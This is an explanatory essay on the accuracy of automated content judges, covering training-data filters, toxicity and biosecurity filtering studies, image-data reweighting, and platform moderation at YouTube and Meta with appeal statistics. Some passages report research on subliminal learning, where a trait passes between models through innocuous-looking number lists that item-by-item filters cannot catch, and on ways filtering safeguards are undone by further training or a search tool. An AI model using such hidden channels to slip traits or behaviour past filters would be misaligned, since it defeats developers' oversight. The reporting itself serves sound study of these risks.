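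Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the blocklist flags 30 in each set. The other filters flag 10 more sentences about the first group and 30 more about the second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 30 of 40 (75%) for the first group and 30 of 60 (50%) for the second. This difference is close to the gap in the table, even though the blocklist flagged 3% of the sentences about each group.

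The guard models' rates have a related problem, because the blocklist mostly contains sexual words and guard models also flag sexual text. If more of the sentences about transgender people came from the blocklist, the guard models would flag more of them even if the word "transgender" had no effect. The gaps may still reflect real bias, which would fit Dodge and colleagues' findings on sexual orientation. Measuring that bias would require the flag rates among all sentences that mention each group.

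The most extreme result was for sentences that mention Central Americans. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of them, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for people from other regions. But Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%, well below its usual rate. It is unlikely that nearly every independently written sentence about Central Americans contains a word from C4's list of mostly sexual terms. More plausibly, many of the sentences are near copies from a few sources, such as advertisements for pornography. The paper doesn't say how many Central American sentences there were or how many documents they came from, so readers can't check. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that these systems discriminate against Central Americans.

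### What a false positive costs

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) reports even lower precision for a different filter. The team ran SafeLM, a classifier that rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), on part of the successor to Dolma. They treated scores of 3 or more as harmful, and about 4.7% of the documents scored that high.

They then had 975 of the documents with a score of 5 labelled again. Only 2.7% (about 26) were confirmed as severe, and 61% were benign, meaning a score of 0 or 1. The remaining 36% fell in between, so some may still be harmful. Typical false positives included computer code, records of web address ownership, and chemical safety data sheets.

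The second set of labels came from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. The audit therefore compares one automated judge with another, and Claude may have been too lenient. However, it is hard to argue that safety data sheets and ownership records are severely harmful, so the classifier clearly made many mistakes. Low precision is also expected when severe harm is this rare.

Minder and colleagues could tolerate the errors because they added comments to the flagged documents instead of deleting them. In each comment, about 53 tokens long, an imagined assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. They deliberately added such comments to a similar amount of benign text, so a false positive only meant one more comment on a harmless document.

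The cost of a mistake can be put into a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a flagged document is harmful, F the cost of acting on an acceptable document, and M the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of inaction, pM, is greater than the expected cost of a false positive, (1 − p)F. This happens when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that leaving a harmful document alone does 5 units of harm and deleting an acceptable one does 1. Deletion then makes sense only if more than 1/6 of flagged documents, or about 17%, are harmful. If an unnecessary comment does 0.05 units of harm, commenting makes sense when more than about 1% are harmful. With a precision of 2.7%, this developer should add comments but not delete. The numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that a comment prevents as much harm as deletion does, but in general a judge can be less precise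 when acting on its mistakes does less harm.

The same team also trained a comparison model that did not learn from any of the flagged documents. Because of the classifier's mistakes, this model missed some ordinary text, including the code and the safety data sheets. The classifier's precision was the same in both cases, but it was acceptable only in the first.

Deleting a single acceptable page from training data usually does less damage than deleting a user's post, because the page stays online and its loss has little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. The damage comes when a filter makes many similar mistakes about one subject or group, leaving the model little text about it to learn from. An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are concentrated in this way, so a developer also needs to know which kinds of text the filter wrongly removes.

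### Harmful text that stays in

Audits of flagged documents can't show how much harm a filter misses. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this about their own audit, which included only documents with scores of 3 or more.

Suppose that SafeLM flags 47,000 out of a million documents and that 4,700 of those are harmful. If one in 2,000 of the other 953,000 documents is harmful, the filter has missed about 480, and its recall is 91%. If one in 200 is harmful, it has missed about 4,800, and its recall is 50%. An audit of the flagged documents would give the same result in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to read a random sample of the documents the filter passed. In a sample of 1,000, a reader would expect to find five harmful documents in the worse case and at most one in the better case.

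The June audit checked some of the text that passed the filters, but mostly with other automated judges. The three guard models examined 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, and each called between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of these filters tries to detect. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or how they represent people, which is much closer to the filters' purpose. But these can't all be assumed to be misses, because the students would have kept much of the content that the guard models flagged.

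The students confirmed that the filters miss at least some content that people would remove, such as a webcam advertisement that had passed all four. Their 500 sentences included others that no filter had flagged. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues give the share that people would keep for flagged content, but not for unflagged content. The share of unflagged sentences that the students would have removed would have given a first, rough idea of how much these filters miss.

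## What happens to models trained on the filtered data?

A filter can make many mistakes with little effect on the finished model, or remove everything its developers wanted gone without changing how the model behaves. Researchers therefore measure a filter's effect by training the same model on filtered and unfiltered data and comparing the results. Filtering has worked best when the target was a narrow scientific subject.

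### Removing risky biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted language models that know little about the biology behind potential bioweapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two steps:

1. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology. Any training document with at least two of these terms went on to the second step. About 92% of documents did not, and stayed in without further checks.
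2. A classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples then decided whether to remove the document.

This blocklist, unlike C4's, only selects documents for further review. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The team also trained a model on data filtered with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

| Training data | Risky biology: all answers shown | Risky biology: answers scored separately | General tests |
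|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Each biology question had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. When the team scored each answer separately, by the probability the model assigned to it, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They did better when they could compare the answers, perhaps because the wording hinted at some of the correct ones. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. The team had removed the questions that other models could get right from the answers alone, but some clues may remain. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

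The effect was also unusually durable. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are typically enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the risky biology documents for 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning the subject. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the main alternative safeguard but made no difference to the filtered models.

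A determined attacker could train for longer than 10,000 steps, though good training documents might be hard to get. An easier way around the filter is to give the model a search tool, which could let it look up what it never learned, since the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

The tests measured knowledge of facts related to bioweapons, which is much less than the ability to make a bioweapon. The documents used to build the blocklist came from the same project as the test questions, so the filter may have been better at removing the material tested than it would be at removing dangerous biology in general.

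### Why toxicity is a harder target

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge but not general tendencies. A laboratory technique appears in relatively few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily work it out from the rest. Insults, by contrast, are made of ordinary words, and a model can learn to express contempt from many pages that no filter would flag.

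False positives also do less damage when the filter's target is narrow. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training stage, about one in nine of those the blocklist removed. By the classifier's standard, most of what the blocklist removed was harmless. The model lost little because so many other pages cover general knowledge. Text by the groups that toxicity filters affect most is harder to replace.

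Experts can largely agree on whether a paper explains how to modify a virus, but raters often disagree about what is toxic. "Unethical" is an even worse category to filter by. A history of a massacre describes terrible acts in order to condemn them, and a model trained without such books would have less material from which to learn why massacres are wrong.

The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is still a hypothesis. O'Brien et al. proposed it to explain two studies from 2025, in which Maini et al. and Li et al. filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data, then gave the finished models safety training. Both teams found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones, and suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. The models in these studies had fewer than 2 billion parameters,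 so larger ones might behave differently.

### Less toxic output, worse detection

In an earlier experiment, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off directly by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*). They tested how often each model wrote toxic text, and how well it recognised toxic text after further training on labelled examples. The table gives the average change from the model trained on unfiltered data.

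| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| C4's blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Reversed: removes the *least* toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model about 5% worse, on average, at recognising toxicity. The loss was larger on one of the hardest test sets, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Answers to ordinary questions also got worse, by 2.7% on average. Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output nearly as much as the blocklist did while removing a third fewer documents, which is a good argument for using a classifier.

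Having less data may explain some of the loss, but probably not all of it. Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that removed more than half of the documents, and the resulting model was slightly better at recognising toxicity.

A developer building a chatbot may accept a 5% loss in recognising toxic text if the model writes half as much of it. The same loss is harder to accept in a model meant to become a guard model or LLM judge, and Longpre and colleagues recommend the reversed filter for that purpose. A developer who needs both kinds of model could train them separately, or keep the toxic text in the training data and later teach the chatbot not to imitate it.

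### When one judge selects the data and scores the model

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the models' output. Many other researchers have done the same, but using one tool for both can make a filter look more effective than it is.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful. The judge flags 60 of the harmful texts and 40 acceptable ones, so the measured rate of harm is 10%. The developer then filters the training data with the same judge, and the new model writes only a fifth as much of the kinds of text that the judge flags:

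| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Harmful but missed | 40 | 40 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Measured harm (all flagged texts) | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harm (all harmful texts) | 100 | 52 |

Measured harm fell by 80% and actual harm by 48%. The filter left in the harmful text that the judge can't detect, so the score misses it too. The score also counts the loss of 32 acceptable texts as an improvement.

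Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) checked such scores against human ratings in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They filtered C4 with Perspective at three thresholds, the strictest of which kept only 22% of the documents, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. Both Perspective's scores and human toxicity ratings fell for the models' output, which means the filtering did reduce toxicity.

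However, people disagreed with Perspective's scores for much of the output that it still rated as toxic. After the strongest measures, which included filtering the model's output as well as its training data, most of the texts with very high scores were false positives. One described a beer, and another advertised double bass lessons.

Many of the other flagged texts mentioned gay people. Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the standard model and 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered one. One of the researchers read 50 texts as a rough check and judged 16 to be false positives, 17 to be toxic and 17 to be unclear.

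The share could rise from 4.1% to 30.2% even if the filtered model wrote no more about gay people than the standard model did. Suppose 41 of every 1,000 flagged texts from the standard model contain the word. If filtering leaves those 41 but cuts the number of flagged texts to 136, their share becomes 30%. Precision falls with the base rate, so as toxic output becomes rarer, the judge's mistakes make up more of what it flags. A developer who keeps trying to lower the score will then mostly teach the model to avoid harmless subjects.

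Scores from a biased judge can also suggest a problem in the model that human raters don't find. Welbl and colleagues gave the filtered model tweets to continue and sampled 25 continuations of each. Perspective labeled at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in white users' English. Human raters, who read 100 continuations for each dialect, found about the same low level of toxicity in both.

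The filtered model was worse than the standard model at predicting text in general, and the decline was larger for African American English. The decline was also larger for sentences about actresses than for sentences about actors, although the standard model had predicted both equally well. The shortage of training data probably explains much of the general decline, but not the gap between actresses and actors.

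Using a second judge to evaluate the trained models would help only if it made different mistakes from the judge that filtered the data. Two classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw comments may both overrate the toxicity of comments containing the word "gay". Deep Ignorance largely avoided this problem by testing the models on questions with known answers, but toxicity has no equivalent set of correct answers.

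### Restoring the balance in image data

Filters can also change what an image generator draws in response to harmless prompts. In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its classifiers to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives, because it reasoned that developers can teach a model new things later but can't easily make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule.

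OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, an earlier generator. For the prompt "a ceo", a version trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, while the version trained on filtered data drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* also mentions both possible causes.

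These reductions seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. The filters may have affected some kinds of picture more than others, or the model may have exaggerated a small difference. OpenAI published no counts for images of executives, so it is hard to tell.

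The company's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. A filter that removes 75% of dog pictures and 50% of cat pictures turns an equal mix into one third dogs and two thirds cats. Counting every remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each image this weight:

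weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories of image rather than the exact rule the filters used. The weights brought both words to within 1% of their original frequency, and the model's images became much more like those of the model trained on unfiltered data.

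Reweighting takes little compute, and developers could also try it on text. However, it can only adjust the weight of data the filter kept. If a blocklist removes every page on a medical subject, reweighting cannot bring that subject back. It also restores the balance of the original data, including any bias.

### Unsafe pictures from safe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how much safer an image generator becomes when its training data contains fewer unsafe images. They trained the same model several times, each time on about 8 million images, varying only the share that LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, had labelled unsafe. They then gave each trained model 1,000 requests for harmless images and 9,000 requests for unsafe ones, and used LlavaGuard to label the results.

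| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering the training data reduced the number of unsafe pictures when the prompt asked for something unsafe, but even the model trained on no flagged images produced many. On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe, whatever its training data. Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality.

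One possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model only on images that four judges had all called safe. Its unsafe rate was 13.6%, so missed images seem to account for about three of the 16.6 percentage points. Using real photographs and other web images instead of computer-generated ones raised the rate to 23.1%.

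The team concludes that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid separately may be able to draw a stabbing. Consistent with this, filtering had its clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, which a model can hardly draw well without examples. The rates for hate and self-harm showed no significant link to the share of unsafe training images. A picture can be hateful because of how its parts fit together, even if each part is harmless. This difference between kinds of harm resembles the one between facts and tendencies in language models.

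LlavaGuard both selected the images and scored the results, but this circularity is less of a concern here because three other judges all flagged less unsafe content from the fully filtered model than from models with more unsafe images in their training data. Their estimates of the fully filtered model's unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. However, all four judges were automated, and several may wrongly flag a harmless response to a prompt for violence because it resembles violence.

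The benefit was also less durable than in Deep Ignorance. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the fully filtered model further on a small set of attractive images that the four judges had classified as safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the other models after the same training. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the model better at drawing in general, including drawing what the unsafe prompts described.

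### What no item-by-item judge can see

A filter that checks images one at a time can't notice that women are disappearing from the collection, or that a model could combine two safe pictures into an unsafe one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a stranger example, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

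1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

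A perfect judge would pass all of these lists, because none of them contains anything harmful. The preference must come from slight patterns across the lists. Suppose the instruction makes the teacher write 7 for 11% of digits instead of 10%. A list of 30 digits would then have 3.3 sevens on average instead of 3, which nobody could tell from chance. But 10,000 such lists would have about 33,000 sevens instead of 30,000, a difference about 18 times the typical random variation. An auditor who knew the normal rate could detect this by examining the whole collection, but still wouldn't know that it had anything to do with cats.

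If a liking for cats can spread this way, a harmful trait might too. That would matter to developers who train models on other models' output and rely on filters to keep it safe.

Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect with two of the three families of downloadable models they tested, but found it fragile. They used a common shortcut called LoRA, which leaves a model's original grid of numbers, W₀, unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

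W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

B and A are two much smaller grids, α controls the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. The preference for cats spread best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both faded at much lower or higher ranks. When the researchers trained all the model's weights, as developers do when they first build a model, the effect disappeared. At certain ranks, the simplest way to imitate the teacher's numbers probably also changes the student's answers about animals.

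The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. One student normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without one.

Accidental transmission through filtered web text therefore seems unlikely, since training on such text normally adjusts the whole model. The risk is harder to dismiss when developers use LoRA to fine-tune a model on another model's output and keep the same system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

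## What happened when platforms cut human reviewers?

Moderating posts leaves a better record of an automated judge's mistakes than filtering training data does, because users can appeal. YouTube cut back human review in spring 2020, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so in 2026. These two periods are especially informative.

### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube's classifiers normally flag suspicious videos for human reviewers to assess. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers find every quarter that millions of these flagged videos don't break its rules. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020. If "millions" means at least two million, then at most 75% of flagged videos (6.1 million of 8.1 million) broke the rules, and the classifiers would have been poor at deciding removals on their own.

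When the pandemic began, YouTube sent its reviewers home and let its classifiers remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of those videos would be acceptable. Removing only what its reduced staff had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up, which YouTube considered the greater danger. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

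The company also tried to reduce the harm each false positive did to creators. It stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless the system's confidence was very high. It assigned extra staff to appeals as well.

The table combines removal counts from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*, appeal counts from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*, and reinstatement counts from The Verge (2020).

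| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | about 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

By these counts, removals rose by 87%, although YouTube wrote that they had more than doubled. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the same months of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals grew by only 27% from that figure, so the first quarter of 2020 may have been unusually low.

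Reinstatements give a rough idea of how the share of mistakes changed. If w is the share of removals that were wrong, and a is the share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appealed and won, then

reinstatements / removals = w × a

The product of a and w rose from 0.67% to 1.40%, so if a stayed the same, w roughly doubled. For example, if a was 10%, then w rose from about 7% to 14%, and the number of wrongly removed videos rose from 410,000 to 1.6 million. If a was 5%, w rose from 13% to 28%.

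YouTube has not published the share of wrongly removed videos that creators appeal, and that share may have changed. Creators who get no strike have less reason to appeal, so it may have fallen, in which case the share of removals that were mistakes more than doubled. On the other hand, The Verge notes that some of the videos reinstated in the second quarter may have been appealed in an earlier one, which would exaggerate the rise.

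These figures show only the policy's downside. Some of the 5.3 million additional removals were surely harmful videos that a reduced staff would have missed, but YouTube gave no estimate of how many. YouTube also lost reviewers and let its classifiers remove more videos at the same time, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

When platforms began cutting human reviewers, York and McSherry (2020) argued that automated moderation must be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. YouTube brought more reviewers back within months. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter.

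### Meta's claim to beat human reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Its older systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones cover those spoken by 98% of people online. Meta reported that in an early test, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals of disabled accounts.

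Meta planned to raise language models' share of review work from about half in mid-2026 to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by heise online.

Meta's main evidence is two averages. It says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations, in a statement that *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes from the Guardian. If both figures are right, this is a real improvement, because changing the threshold for flagging content would normally reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

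But Meta has not said what counts as a mistake. It could mean only removing an acceptable post, or also missing a harmful one. The table uses invented numbers for human reviewers who judge a set of posts, 2,000 of them harmful, and applies Meta's two percentages under each definition.

| | Human reviewers | AI, if only wrongful removals count | AI, if all errors count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 1,500 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
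| Harmful posts missed | 500 | 350 | 350 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 500 | 435 | 520 |

If all errors count, the total falls from 1,000 to 870, as Meta says, but the AI removes 20 more acceptable posts than people did. The AI is the better judge overall in this example, but users would be right to say that wrongful removals had become more common.

The size of the gain also depends on how often the human reviewers were wrong, which Meta hasn't published. If 10 of every 100 human removals were mistakes, 13% fewer mistakes would spare many users at Meta's scale but still leave 8.7 per 100.

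### Who decides what a mistake is?

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares its AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. These experts probably supply the reference labels, and the "humans" in Meta's claim that the AI beats humans are probably ordinary reviewers. If so, the claim means that the AI agrees with the experts more often than ordinary reviewers do. This is a sensible test of whether the AI applies Meta's rules consistently, especially since human moderators often overrule each other. But it can't detect errors that the experts share, such as misreading posts in a dialect none of them knows.

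The training data could strengthen this effect. Heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. The models may therefore have learned the reviewers' habits along with the rules.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe, because Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the 13% and 10% as results of tests since March. Meta used the same two numbers in July, and in November it attributed them to "the latest tests". Either the results have stayed the same, or Meta is repeating older ones.

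An average across languages can hide large differences. If human reviewers made 800 mistakes on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages, and the AI made 600 and 270, the AI's total would be 13% lower, but it would make 35% more mistakes outside English. Meta hasn't published results by language for these tests, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. The leaked figure on Arabic posts is a reason to ask for those results.

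### Meta's published error rates

Meta also publishes its precision, which combines removals by people and programs. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content the company has acted on. A second reviewer sometimes checks the label, and a third breaks ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

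About one removal in 11 on Facebook was wrong, and about one in 12 or 13 on Instagram. These error rates are substantial, but the best public evidence in Meta's favor is that they did not rise while it was replacing reviewers, and Instagram's seems to have fallen considerably.

Meta says the measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions and that it is still expanding coverage, so the 2025 and 2026 figures may not cover the same kinds of removal. The measure covers pieces of content, so it may leave out disabled accounts. It also does not account for harmful posts that Meta missed.

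The labels contain errors too, which can make precision look too low or too high. If 95% of removals were correct and the labellers got 5% of both kinds wrong at random, measured precision would be

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

or about 90%. But if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes as the judge, measured precision will be too high.

Meta emphasizes that it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in the third quarter of 2025. The percentage is so low because the total includes all the posts that nobody would have considered removing. If the total was 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million posts in three months.

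To track harmful content left up, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This measure also depends on labels. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributes an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to a change in how it trained its reviewers. The report also says that Meta would begin using AI to help measure prevalence.

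The next report showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, which may be right. However, if similar models now help label the sample used to estimate prevalence, part of the reported fall could be false. The same problem can arise when one judge both filters a model's training data and scores the model.

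A platform can also make fewer mistakes because it removes less content. In early 2025, Meta reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States but did not explain how it calculated the figure, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Meta had recently scaled back its automated searches for some kinds of rule-breaking, and spam removals had halved.

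### What staff and users report

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November 2026. They said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. They also said that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. One called the situation "a mess" and described trying to reach teams that no longer existed. (Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have only two thirds or half of their former staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says instead that layoffs cut some groups *by* half or two thirds.)

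Employees can see problems that an average hides, but those who talk to reporters may have had the worst experiences, and some have reason to fear for their jobs. Their accounts also cover two changes at once, the new AI and the cuts to human reviewers. If fewer people are available to correct errors, users will suffer more from them even if the AI makes no more errors than earlier systems did.

Meta reduced the number of people moderating EU content from about 7,700 to 5,900 within months, according to Shopifreaks (2026). Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* recounts an August Reuters investigation, which found that executives had considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May but cancelled a second round of layoffs planned for November, after internal data had begun to suggest that AI agents were raising productivity less than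 expected. However, the investigation covered Meta's workforce in general and doesn't show how accurately the company moderates posts.

Reports of wrongful bans came in July. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times article about five cases. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for fraud. Meta rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and allowed no further review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

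Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts. If so, the cases are not evidence against the new systems, though they show that a company can leave a badly wrong automated decision in place for months.

It is also unclear who handles appeals. Meta says people make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account, but Constantin describes Hanson's rejection as automated. Hanson could not tell from the reply whether anyone had looked at her account. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

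These stories can't establish an error rate, because calculating one requires the total number of bans as well as the number of wrongful ones. If a company bans 10 million accounts and is right 99.5% of the time, it still bans 50,000 wrongly, enough for many true stories in newspapers and online forums. A much less accurate company could produce the same number of stories from fewer bans.

Counts by campaign groups have the same limitation. Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Takedowns may have become more common, or more people may have heard of the group and reported theirs. Some of the takedowns may have been justified.

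### Why successful appeals undercount mistakes

A wrongful removal is counted as a successful appeal only if the user notices it, has a way to appeal, takes the trouble to do so, and persuades the reviewer. Suppose that 90% of users notice, 80% of those can appeal, 10% of those do, and reviewers correctly reverse 80% of the wrongful removals they see. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.058

so 100,000 wrongful removals would lead to about 5,800 successful appeals. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find, this number would fall, and the platform might seem to have become more accurate.

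Some users have no working way to appeal, so their cases never enter the appeal figures. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, wrote that people with disabled accounts are "often unable to appeal" (quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI*, 2026).

By contrast, the share of appeals that succeed normally overstates the share of removals that are mistaken, because people are more likely to appeal when they believe they did nothing wrong. YouTube reinstated half of the videos whose owners appealed in spring 2020, but that doesn't mean half of its 11.4 million removals were wrong.

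Appeals against removals also can't reveal harmful content that a judge missed, because nobody appeals when a platform leaves their post up. A platform that removed almost nothing would have hardly any successful appeals. Appeals can reveal missed content only if someone other than the person who posted it can challenge the decision to leave it up.

In the EU, people who report a post can do this. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, accepts complaints about content left up as well as content removed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. These are its results for cases in which it could see the content:

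| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left up reported content | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | under 150 | 35% |

The centre applies each platform's own rules, so its disagreements don't come from a stricter or more lenient policy. It found against platforms in 1,006 of 1,433 disputes (70%) over alleged hate speech they had left up. This suggests that missed hate speech, including posts about Roma, migrants and LGBT people, is a real problem that a debate confined to wrongful removals would overlook.

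But people still chose to bring these disputes, so the percentages are not error rates for all decisions. Users have to complete the form in one of seven languages, which probably discourages speakers of others. The results also don't separate automated decisions from human ones, and they too exclude harmful posts that nobody reported.

The centre decided another 7,378 disputes in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Including these would raise the share of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't cooperate. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and could review fewer than 150, so Europeans in the same position as the users in the July cases would seldom have got an independent verdict, and the centre's decisions are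 not binding.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The right to bring these disputes comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Several of its other rules apply directly to automated judges:

- Article 15 requires providers to publish how they use automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and to describe any safeguards.
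- Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break down these accuracy indicators by official EU language.
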